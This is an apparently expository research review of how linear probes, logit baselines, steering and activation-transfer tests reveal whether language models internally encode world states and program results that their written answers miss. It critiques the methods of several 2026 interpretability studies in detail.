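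Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used far more data, from 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 real programming tasks. Their probes predicted whether the current code parsed, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start and whether it broke a test that had passed before. These facts summarise the program's quality but don't include the value of any variable.

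The best probe for passing all tests had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen passing case a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one 83% of the time. Silva and colleagues kept all runs of the same task together in either the training or the test data. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50. The real probes still worked when moved to another benchmark, though with somewhat lower scores.

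These controls don't rule out that the probe detects easy tasks. An easy task is more likely to end in correct code, and the description alone may reveal that it is easy. A better test would compare working and broken versions of the code for the same task, or measure how well a probe does before the agent has edited anything.

The same doubt applies to their finding that the probes can predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps in advance. At 25 steps, the AUC had fallen to roughly 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. Half the runs contained two edits or fewer, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. A baseline that repeats the current label, like the one Jin and Rinard used for the robot, would show how much of the score comes from anticipating new edits.

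### What success and failure leave open

A probe can accurately read a fact from a model's activations even if the model never uses that fact. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes such a case in simple procedural texts. Probes had found information about the state of the world, but tests of the models' predictions suggested that the models either didn't capture that state or didn't use it. Silva and colleagues likewise write that their probes don't establish that the agents act on the information they find. Only an intervention can establish that, and it has to be specific. For example, editing a model's representation of one disc in Othello should change the predicted moves that depend on that disc and leave the others unchanged.

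A failed probe is just as easy to misread. The labels may not match how the network stores the fact, as with black and white in Othello. The fact may also be available only at other words, or in a form that no linear probe can use. Li, Nye and Andreas saw signs of this in Alchemy. Their linear probe read 7.6% of whole states from BART's activations, while a full BART decoder trained on the same activations got 53.5%. The decoder may have done some of the pouring and mixing itself, which would explain part of the difference, although it got 0% with an untrained encoder. Before concluding that a fact is missing, a tester should try other labels, words and layers, and a stronger probe with a control like Jin and Rinard's.

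The tester has to record both the probe's answer and the model's written answer for each case, because average scores don't show whether the two are wrong on the same cases. If both are right 80% of the time, their errors could fall on the same cases or on entirely different ones.

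## Comparing decoded states with predictions on the same cases

A tester compares a probe with a model's written predictions by scoring both on every case. In the kitchen example, a case is one description and one action. The model writes whether the cup ends up full, the probe predicts the same fact from the activations, and the tester counts how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. The tester should use other cases to fit the probe and choose which layer it reads.

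These four counts can vary a lot even if the average scores stay the same. If the model and the probe are each right on 80 of 100 cases, for example, any of these results is possible:

| | Same errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the prediction right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the probe right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |

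The probe gives the right answer on every case the model got wrong if the two share no errors, and on none of those cases if they make the same errors.

### What each cell may mean

If the decoded state and the prediction are both correct, the model may have worked out the state and used it to write the answer. But the probe and the model may also have learned the same shortcut, such as answering "full" whenever the text mentions a running tap.

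Cases where only the probe is right are the basis for claims that a model encodes information that its predictions don't reflect. In these cases, the activations may well contain the right state, and the later computation may fail to use it. But the probe may have worked out the answer itself or picked up a clue in the prompt, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct prediction because of its wording. The probe may also be right by chance. When the model is wrong about a yes-or-no fact, any probe that disagrees with it is right, so random guessing would give the right answer for half of the model's errors on average.

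If the prediction is right but the decoded state is wrong, the probe has probably missed something the model used. The probe may have been applied to the wrong words, or the model may not need the fact at all. Tang and colleagues used a probe to look for the contents of all seven boxes at a single word, and a probe like that could easily produce many such cases.

When the prediction and the decoded state are both wrong, the tester should check whether they match. Suppose a beaker holds green liquid, the model writes "red" and the probe also decodes "red". The model probably computed the wrong state and then reported it accurately, so the match is better evidence of a faulty world model than a wrong prediction alone. If the probe decodes "blue" instead, it's hard to conclude much.

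### Planners that rank valid moves badly

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, compared probes with output probabilities in two planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. In their simplified version of Logistics, an airplane carries packages between locations. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on plans that consisted of a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions. The plans came from three sources:

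- **Random walks:** A program picks valid actions at random and treats the state it ends up in as the goal.
- **Cycle-free random walks:** The program does the same but never returns to a state it has already visited.
- **Optimal plans:** A conventional planning program searches for an efficient route to the goal.

On new problems of the same size, with three to five blocks or three to four packages, the models reached the goal about 99% of the time.

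Emami and colleagues then cut off each model's plan at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, including the invalid ones. Linear probes on the activations at the appended action predicted whether it was valid. The probes' F1 scores were close to 1.0 by the middle layers, regardless of which plans the model had learned from.

For the comparison with the model's output, Emami and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of each action's tokens. They counted a plan as a success only if every valid action scored higher than every invalid one. By this measure, the models differed enormously:

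| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 36% | 33% | about 35% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | about 7% |

Emami and colleagues relate this result to earlier findings that language models "know more than they say". The models trained on optimal plans encode which actions are valid, but their output probabilities don't reflect this.

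This reading has several problems. The two scores aren't comparable, because F1 counts individual actions while the ranking is all or nothing. With five blocks, there are 50 possible actions. If the blocks stand in three stacks and the arm is empty, only three of these are valid, namely lifting the top block of each stack. The model has to rank all three above the other 47, which makes 141 comparisons. If it got each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would succeed only

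0.99¹⁴¹ ≈ 0.24

or 24% of the time. A fairer test would rank the actions by the probe's score as well and apply the same rule.

More seriously, the ranking penalises a model for giving good moves more probability than other valid ones. The prompt includes the goal, and a model trained on optimal plans has learned to write the action that leads there. If the goal requires lifting the red block, lifting the blue one is valid but useless, and training doesn't teach the model to give it more probability than an impossible action. The measured probabilities fit this explanation. The models gave almost all the probability to the action they chose, and those trained on optimal plans gave very little to any alternative, valid or not. Cycle-free walks also teach a model to avoid some valid moves, since they never undo a step. Only the ordinary random walks train a model to treat every valid move as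 a possible continuation. The low ranking scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can't express which actions are valid.

Emami and colleagues also ran no causal tests, such as changing the activations, and they write that it is unclear whether the models use the representations in planning. They analysed only plans without invalid actions, so there is no probe result for the step just before a model chose an invalid action, where it would be most useful.

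### Facts, written states and larger problems

Performance varied much more among the probes for individual facts about the puzzles than among the probes for valid actions. In Blocksworld, the fact probes predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty but predicted poorly which block was on top of which. In Logistics, the hardest fact to predict was each package's location. A simulator has to keep the positions of blocks and packages up to date, so Emami and colleagues conclude that the models recovered the world model only partially.

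Part of the difference may come from the labels, since the arm is empty about half the time but a given block is rarely on top of another given block. Where the probes read from may matter too. The arm can lift the red block off the blue block only if red is on blue, and the action probes got such cases right almost every time. The activations must therefore contain this fact when the appended action names both blocks, but the probes for individual facts had to read it even when the action was about other blocks.

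Emami and colleagues also trained models to write out the full state after each action, so the models were simulators as well as planners. The table shows how many plans contained at least one wrong state and how many reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

| Training plans | Blocksworld: wrong state | Blocksworld: goal reached | Logistics: wrong state | Logistics: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
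| Random walks | 15% | 75% | 3% | 5% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 0% | 98% | 29% | 2% |
| Optimal plans | 3% | 92% | 1% | 98% |

The random-walk models in Logistics simulated well but were very poor at planning. They produced no wrong state in 97% of their plans, but only 5% of the plans reached the goal. With more training plans, the average share of goals reached rose to 97%. Some of the other numbers are unstable, such as the 15%, which has a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs.

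The models trained on cycle-free walks in Logistics come closest to the case where the probe is right and the prediction is wrong. They wrote a wrong state in 29% of their plans, although probes could still decode almost perfectly which actions were valid. But these results are averages of two different things, so filling in the two-by-two table would require taking the plans with a wrong state and probing for the particular fact that the model got wrong.

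On 261 larger problems with six to ten blocks, the models trained on random walks never reached the goal, although 51% to 72% of their plans, depending on the number of blocks, contained only valid actions. The models trained on cycle-free walks reached the goal 53% of the time with six blocks and never with ten, while those trained on optimal plans reached it 59% of the time with six blocks and 6% with ten. The random-walk models had ranked valid actions best on small problems, but they did worst on the larger ones and lost the ability to rank valid actions there. The probes for valid actions still worked well for all the models, so a good probe score did not indicate which models could solve the larger problems.

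### Recalling pairs

Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the probe and the output on the same trials, but its main task is recall and doesn't involve simulating an action. The prompt lists six pairs of words, such as "pilot: paint", followed by distracting text and then "The task for pilot is:". The pairs are random, so the model can't answer from general knowledge, and nothing in the prompt changes them.

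One of the models was Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. At the end of training, it got 272 of 400 trials wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha sorted these errors by whether a probe decoded the right answer and whether the model gave that answer a probability of at least 1/6, the chance of picking it at random from the six words.

| | Model's probability at least 1/6 | Model's probability below 1/6 | All errors |
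|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 78 | 147 | 225 |
| Probe wrong | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 85 | 187 | 272 |

The probe was right on 225 of the model's 272 errors, or 83%, while guessing among the six words would get about 45. These results cover only half of the two-by-two table, namely how often only the probe was right and how often both were wrong. The other half would need the probe's results on the 128 trials that the model got right.

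The gap grew during training. After 1,000 training steps, the model made 330 errors and the probe was right on 75 of them (23%). Between then and the end of training, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 32%, much less than the probe's accuracy on the errors did. Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately for each copy of the model, so part of the increase could come from that choice.

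*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study of 16 models with eight pairs per prompt, tested whether the probe was just picking up a word that appears in the prompt. The study kept the list fixed and changed only the word in the question. The probe named the new word's partner about 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so it must have used something specific to the question.

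The result may not carry over to simulation, because even a simple state change removed most of the probe's advantage. In a version of the task where a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probe was right on only about 31% of Pythia-1.4B's errors, close to guessing.

### Why a probe needs the logits as a baseline

A model's written answer shows only which option had the highest logit. If the probe is right where the answer is wrong, the correct information may still have reached the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample, which works like this in the kitchen:

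| True state of the cup | Logit for "empty" | Logit for "full" | Probability of "full" | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −2 | 12% | "empty" |
| Full | 0 | −1 | 27% | "empty" |

Suppose a model always writes "empty", so it is wrong about every full cup, while a probe of its last layer's activations is right every time. The logit for "full" also distinguishes the cups, because it is −1 for full cups and −2 for empty ones. The information therefore reaches the logits and is lost only in the final choice between the two words, although the probe's better score could suggest that it was lost earlier.

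In general, let Z be the correct answer, R the activations just before the output, S the logits and Ẑ the option with the highest logit. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. Each step can lose information and none can add any. Comparing a probe with the written answer covers both steps at once. To find out whether information disappears before the logits, a tester has to fit a second classifier to the logits and compare it with the probe on the same cases.

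Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B with new wording in the test prompts. On 193 errors at the end of training, the classifier trained on activations was right 14.0% of the time and the one trained on logits 18.1%. They found no sign that the activations contained more than the logits. This is weak evidence either way, because both classifiers did poorly. The classifiers had only about 20 training examples for each possible answer, and the activation classifier had to use the final layer, whereas the 83% result came from a layer chosen because probes worked well there.

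The same comparison on Python programs is closer to simulation, because the six models tested had to track a variable's value through a program. When a model answered wrongly, probes recovered the right value about six to nine times as often as guessing would. But the probes didn't beat reading the logits for any of the six models. The right value was often the model's second choice (29% to 41%, depending on the model). A tester who compared the probes only with the written answers would have reported hidden knowledge in all six models.

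Other tests with computed values were less successful. On real programs, probes of four code models did about as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. On texts about objects in boxes, they recovered the contents stated at the start 54% to 87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29%.

### Repairing answers by steering

If the activations contain the right answer, strengthening it there might correct the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Their vector pointed from the answer the model was about to write towards the answer the probe had found, and was half as long as the activation vector. If the two answers agreed, they added nothing. For comparison, they also steered towards the true answer and in a random direction.

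| Pythia-1.4B, training step | Errors | Repaired by true answer | Repaired by probe's answer | Repaired by random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the end of training, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors and raised accuracy on all trials from 32% to 75%. At step 8,000, the same method slightly lowered overall accuracy because it also made some correct answers wrong.

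Steering towards the true answer repaired 80% of the errors at step 8,000 (middle row), although the probe could read few of the right answers at that stage. Such repairs don't show that the model had worked out the answer, because the tester supplies it. Steering towards the probe's answer is better evidence, since the information comes from the model's own activations, but it still doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to write its answers.

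The effect varies a lot between models. In the eight models that Ravulapalli and colleagues steered for the earlier study, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 43 points, and by 16.8 on average. Two of them had little room to improve. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, accuracy rose by only 4 points, and even steering towards the true answer repaired 18% of the errors. The tested layer seems to have had little influence on that model's answer.

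### When a probe beats the answer

A model can fail a behavioural test because of one badly placed threshold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on the model's internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for types of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

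Most of this information was also in the logits. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the one for "no", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. Used as a score, this difference had an AUC of 0.887. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the usual cut-off of zero with one fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%), mainly because they centred the differences on zero. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

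Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations in which the written answers are uninformative:

| Probe | Logit difference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Miscalibrated: a different cut-off can repair the answers |
| Good | Near chance | Concealed: reading the information requires access to the activations |
| Near chance | Near chance | Absent, at least in a form that a linear probe can read |

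Their figures for the 4-billion-parameter version also make it possible to fill in the whole two-by-two table. The model got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong, and the probe was right on 63.4% of those and 95.0% of all trials. That gives:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1,088 | 30 |
| Answer wrong | 52 | 30 |

The probe was wrong on 37% of the cases the model got wrong but on less than 3% of the others, so mostly the same arguments were hard for both. Using the probe's answers instead of the model's would fix 52 of the model's 82 errors and introduce 30 new ones. The probe's 95% accuracy makes this sound much more impressive than it is, since the questions are yes-or-no and coin flips would have been right on about 41 of the 82 errors.

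Villuri and colleagues' second task is a small simulation. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a given final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" to everything. For paths of two or three moves, the probe had an AUC of 0.704 and the logit difference had an AUC of 0.587. For four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.581 and 0.538. On the short paths, the model seems to have partly computed the ant's position, but some of that information didn't reach the logits. On the longer paths, neither the probe nor the logit difference distinguished correct positions from wrong ones well.

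A probe can also detect a fact accurately without being able to predict errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly put a wrong number into an earlier step. In all five model settings, a linear probe detected the wrong number with an AUC above 0.98. On the altered problems alone, the same probe couldn't predict whether the change would make the final answer wrong (0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance).

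The activations may still contain a sign of the coming failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect the altered number, not to predict the outcome, and every case in the second test contained an altered number. Most of the models also solved less than a third of the unaltered problems, so few answers could change from right to wrong. Knowing that something earlier is wrong doesn't show what the model will write next, so a tester should probe for the particular fact that the prediction depends on.

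### Does probe accuracy predict simulation accuracy?

A search in December 2026 found no study that directly tests whether models whose states are easier to decode are also better simulators of text games. Such a study would measure probe accuracy and next-state accuracy for several models on the same transitions. The related evidence is mixed.

Ravulapalli and colleagues found some support in their recall task. Across 14 models, those with higher accuracy on the task tended to have higher probe accuracy on their remaining errors, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But the task tests recall, and the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

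Other work shows that predictions can improve a great deal without any change in the probe score. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models can encode a structure they learned from the prompt and still fail to use it. Even the best reasoning models they tested were unreliable. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) adapted one of the tasks from that paper. Each place on a hidden grid has the name of a fruit. The model reads the names along a random walk and then has to say which fruit is two steps to the right of another.

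Matsutani and colleagues placed up to 32 solved examples from other grids before the question. Accuracy rose, but a probe for which fruits were neighbours did about equally well with and without the examples. They then erased the information the probe used. Compared with erasing random directions, this reduced the probability of the right answer more when the prompt contained examples. So the examples seem to have helped the model use a map it already had, although they may also have taught it shortcuts, such as ruling out some fruits. The map never changes in this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same happens when an action changes the state.

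The closest comparison in a text world with actions comes from *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 steps, Okcu and colleagues compared the state that probes decoded with the move the model chose. After the model reasoned in writing, its moves fitted its apparent preferences and the decoded state better, but the probes decoded the state less accurately. For example, in situations new to the probe, its accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

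This study scores moves, not predictions, and a model can choose a move that it correctly predicts will fail. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall and then, when asked, correctly reported that the wall blocked the way. Their analysis of steps where every probe was right should also be read with caution. It covers 77% of all steps, far more than the probes' accuracy on new situations would allow, so most of these steps must come from situations that the probes had seen in training.

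A direct study could use the ByteSized32 games, which record the true state before and after every action. For each model, the researchers would score the predicted change and probe the model's activations for the same change, using the logits as a baseline. They would need many models of similar size, or several training stages of one model, because larger models may be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. They would also have to score dynamic transitions separately, because a probe that reads the old state and a model that copies it would agree on every static transition.

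## Locating where a correct internal answer is lost

If a probe finds the right answer where the model writes a wrong one, the model left some information unused, but the comparison doesn't show at which layer the answer was lost. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the right answer through every layer while models predicted the results of short Python programs. The paper is the most detailed account so far of how a model can represent a program's correct result internally and still output a wrong one.

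The researchers generated 24,300 programs in six groups: passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, if-else branches, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Every answer is a single digit. The prompt contains the program and a comment that breaks off just before the answer, and all measurements use activations at the prompt's last position. Most results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They also tested 15 other models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

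### When an answer is readable and when it is usable

One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. The pair becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and finally (5, 6), so the program returns 5 as the value of a. At each layer, the researchers took two measurements:

1. A linear probe, trained on other programs, predicts the answer from the activation. It chooses between the ten digits and "not a single digit", so it doesn't have to name a digit when it finds none.
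2. In a *transfer test*, the researchers copy the same activation into a separate run of the model. The prompt for this run has the unfinished comment but no code. The copied activation replaces the one at the last position after the same layer, and the model's remaining layers compute the next token from it.

In the transfer test, the remaining layers have no access to the program, so the information that the answer is 5 has to come from the copied activation. On its own, the short prompt strongly biases the model toward the digit 1, so the researchers subtract the logits that the prompt produces without a copied activation.

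An answer becomes *readable* at the first layer where the probe is right, and *usable* at the first layer where the probe and the transfer test are both right. The paper calls these stages Availability and Readiness, and the gap between them Brewing. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap averaged 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across all 16 models, it ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth.

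The gap can't be negative, because an answer counts as usable only if the probe is also right. When the two measurements are considered separately, the probe was right no later than the transfer test in 74.2% of cases.

Lucky guesses can also make an answer look readable too early, since the probe is tested at every layer. Across the 16 models, arithmetic answers became readable 19% of the way through the network on average, which is surprisingly early for up to four steps of calculation. Under a stricter rule that required two or three correct layers in a row, the average gap stayed at around 10 layers. Luck is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a lucky guess can last for several of them.

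The transfer test doesn't seem to depend much on the wording of the short prompt. Three other prompts gave almost the same pattern of accuracy across layers, with an average correlation of 0.97.

### Four outcomes

The researchers sorted the programs by whether the answer became usable and what happened afterwards. The shares in the table are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, calculated from the published figures. They exclude the 3% of programs whose answer the probe never read correctly.

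| Name in the paper | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The answer becomes usable, and the model prints it | 41% |
| Overprocessed | The answer becomes usable, but the model prints something else | 26% |
| Misresolved | The answer is readable but never usable, and the late layers favour one wrong digit | 8% |
| Unresolved | The answer is readable but never usable, and the late layers don't clearly favour any digit | 24% |

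The share of resolved programs differs from the model's accuracy. The model still gave the right digit for 17.7% of the programs whose answer never became usable. These 1,460 programs account for 13% of the model's 11,265 right answers. Many of them were easy, and in some groups the answer often appeared in the code. The model may have produced these answers by looking back at the code, which the transfer test prevents.

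For 48% of the model's wrong outputs, the program's right answer had been usable at an earlier layer. The number of independent programs may be smaller than the totals, since all 24 counts the paper gives for individual groups are divisible by five.

### Arithmetic and function calls

Harder arithmetic and deeper function calls both reduced the share of resolved programs. Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that later layers usually overwrite the arithmetic answers, while the answers to nested function calls usually never become usable. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of resolved programs fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and the share of overwritten answers (usable before the model printed something else) rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When function calls went from one level deep to three, the share of resolved programs fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and the share of unresolved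 ones rose from 19.1% to 57.4%.

The published figures make it possible to calculate how often an answer became usable and how often the model then kept it:

| Programs | Answer became usable | Usable answer kept | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, two steps | 68% | 63% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, four steps | 60% | 21% | 12.6% |
| Function calls, one level | about 79% | 77% | 61.1% |
| Function calls, three levels | about 40% | 6% | 2.5% |

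The paper's explanation fits the arithmetic results well but the function-call results only partly. Fewer answers became usable, which accounts for about two thirds of the percentage-point drop, but the model also lost nearly all the answers that did become usable.

Some of those losses may not be real. If the model can't work out a program's answer, the probe and the transfer test may still both give the right digit by chance at one of the 28 layers. The analysis would then count an answer as formed and overwritten when the model never had it. Requiring three correct layers in a row removed about a quarter of all usable answers, but the paper doesn't report the stricter results by call depth.

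### Putting an earlier activation back

If later layers overwrite a usable answer, restoring the earlier activation should help. The researchers took the activation from the layer where the answer became usable and mixed it into the activation two layers later, in a ratio of 30 to 70. This corrected 47.8% of the overwritten answers on average, ranging from 36.7% for function calls to 67.3% for values passed along unchanged. The effect was weaker when they inserted the activation four or six layers later.

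As a control, they applied the same treatment to programs that the model had got right. It made 23% of these answers wrong on average, but 40% for arithmetic, where it corrected about the same share of the overwritten answers.

The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, as did steering towards the true answer in Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall experiments. Here the researchers need the answer to find the layer where it became usable, and the activation they insert has already produced the right digit in another prompt. Mixing in activations from other early layers of the same run would show how much the repair depends on choosing that layer.

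For unresolved programs, the researchers took the activation from the layer where the answer first became readable and mixed it into the activation four layers from the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers, depending on the group, while 84% to 100% of the right answers in the control stayed right. Switching to another digit at random would have corrected about 11% of the wrong answers, so the readable information was useful in some cases.

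Another experiment shows that whether an answer counts as "usable" depends on the test conditions. The researchers copied activations into a differently worded prompt, allowed any token as the answer and didn't correct for the prompt's bias toward certain answers. The model produced the right digit 3% to 18% of the time with activations from before the usable layer and 20% to 44% of the time with activations from that layer. The increase supports the distinction between readable and usable answers, although most transfers from the usable layer still failed.

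*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a similar loss in a much simpler task. When Llama-3.2-1B had to count ten repetitions of "apple", it answered 8, although probes could recover the count almost perfectly at every layer. The 8 first became the leading answer after a *feed-forward block* (or MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites the correct count.

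This is weaker evidence of overwriting. The number of words determines the prompt's length, so the probe may have detected the position of the last token instead of a count. The leading answer just before the block was 12, not 10, so there is no sign that the right answer was ahead then. A transfer test could show whether the count was ever usable.

### Loops and the same loops written out

A loop and its written-out (unrolled) version perform the same updates and return the same answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 35.5% of the loops and 28.0% of the unrolled versions. The answers became readable at about the same depth in both, but more of the unrolled programs were unresolved (34.9% against 23.8%). Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's behavioural test, which prompted this comparison, found a much larger drop on unrolled programs, but much of that drop probably comes from how they calculated the scores.

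To find the source of the difference, Chen, Guo and colleagues examined 107 pairs of programs that update two variables together, like the example with a and b. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the activation to get a logit for the correct digit. The logits for the two versions stayed close through layer 21. After that, the loop version's logit was higher, and the gap reached 2.76 at layer 26.

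The researchers attributed this lead mainly to the feed-forward blocks. Over layers 22 to 27, these blocks added 1.34 to the lead, while attention, which brings in information from other tokens, reduced it by 0.97. The net gain is only 0.37, so either the last layer cancels most of the lead or this breakdown misses part of the cause.

They then copied outputs from the loop run into the matching written-out run, using 70 pairs in which the written-out version had given a wrong answer:

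| What they copied | Logit gap closed | Outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs at layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output at layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output at layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |

The transplant at two layers closed most of the gap between the right digit's logits in the two runs, but it corrected few answers because a wrong digit could still have a higher logit. Suppose the right digit has a logit of 10 in the loop run and 9 in the written-out run, where a wrong digit has 11. Closing 82.6% of the gap raises the right digit to about 9.8, so the model still prints the wrong one.

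The unrelated program is a control for only one layer, where the matching program closed about twice as much of the gap as the unrelated one and corrected one more output. The 13 corrections from copying two layers have no such control. The experiment is good evidence that the late feed-forward blocks contribute to the loop's advantage, but it doesn't explain most of the wrong answers.

Models also differ in which component causes late changes. When the researchers traced how a wrong digit overtook the right one, they found that the cause was usually attention in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and feed-forward blocks in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models.

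### Maps that a model holds but doesn't use

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the model's response. On their hidden-grid task, open models and Gemini 2.5 did far better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so most of the difficulty was in building a usable map from the random walk, not in learning the rule.

In experiments by Matsutani and colleagues, solved examples from other grids helped the models. The examples didn't make the map easier to decode, but they did change where it was in the activations, since probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. With examples, the model also attended less to the task's instructions and more to the random walk when it was about to answer. Perhaps the examples put the map into a form that later layers can read.

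In their erasure test, removing the map did more harm, relative to removing random directions, with 16 examples than with none. This held for all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of them.

Much of this change comes from the control, random erasure. For the smallest Qwen3 model on a four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.117 without examples and 0.106 with them, while the damage from random erasure fell from 0.221 to 0.052. Adding examples reduced the damage from random erasure in all 15 combinations, but increased the damage from erasing the map in only eight. Measured as a relative drop in probability, the damage from erasing the map did tend to grow. The examples probably increase the use of the map somewhat, but the evidence is less direct than the number of significant results suggests.

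The examples also teach models to answer by elimination. On a four-by-four grid, the solved pairs in the question rule out all but three of the 16 words. Qwen3 models did nearly as well with shuffled walks, which remove most of the information about the map. But elimination doesn't explain everything, because accuracy among the three remaining words was better than chance. GPT-6.1-Terra, a stronger closed model that had to answer without written reasoning, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples and did clearly worse with shuffled walks. A tester who finds an unused state should therefore try worked examples from other worlds before concluding that the model can't use it.

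### What to measure when a model reasons in text

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested open models of modest size on short programs with single-digit answers, and required the models to answer immediately. They also ran a pilot on 200 programs with two-digit answers. The gap between readable and usable internal answers remained for the tens digit, but the results for the ones digit depended on whether the model had written the tens digit correctly.

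Current models usually reason in writing first, so they no longer have to carry a value through to the answer in a single pass through the layers. The value can still be lost if the model writes it incorrectly, doesn't use it later or miscopies it into the final answer.

A probe can sometimes find a model's final answer early in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to decode the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well before a monitor could identify them from the text, especially on easy recall questions.

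A probe may only be picking up the next word the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate the model would mention and for its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. However, in another experiment with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. Tests of program simulation should likewise use separate probes for the next value the model will write and for the program's final output.

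Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the transfer test in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They copied activations from written solutions to arithmetic word problems into prompts that asked for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied activation led to the right answer.

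That last figure is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers. With 1,000 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The success rate of individual attempts, roughly 20% to 31% depending on depth, is more informative. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still produced the right answer.

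The model could also write a response of any length after receiving the activation. Activations from verbs worked better than those from numbers and more often led the model to write out its reasoning. Some of these activations may therefore have prompted the model to solve the problem again instead of giving it the answer.

To find where a reasoning model loses a value during a simulated run, a tester would need to:

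1. Record the true value, the written value and the value a probe reads just before the model writes it, at each step of the program.
2. Copy the activation into a prompt without the program or the earlier reasoning, and allow only the value as an answer, so that the model can't start reasoning again.
3. Change the written value and the activation separately, and check which change affects the next step.
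4. Compare the last value in the reasoning with the final answer and its logits, to catch copying errors.

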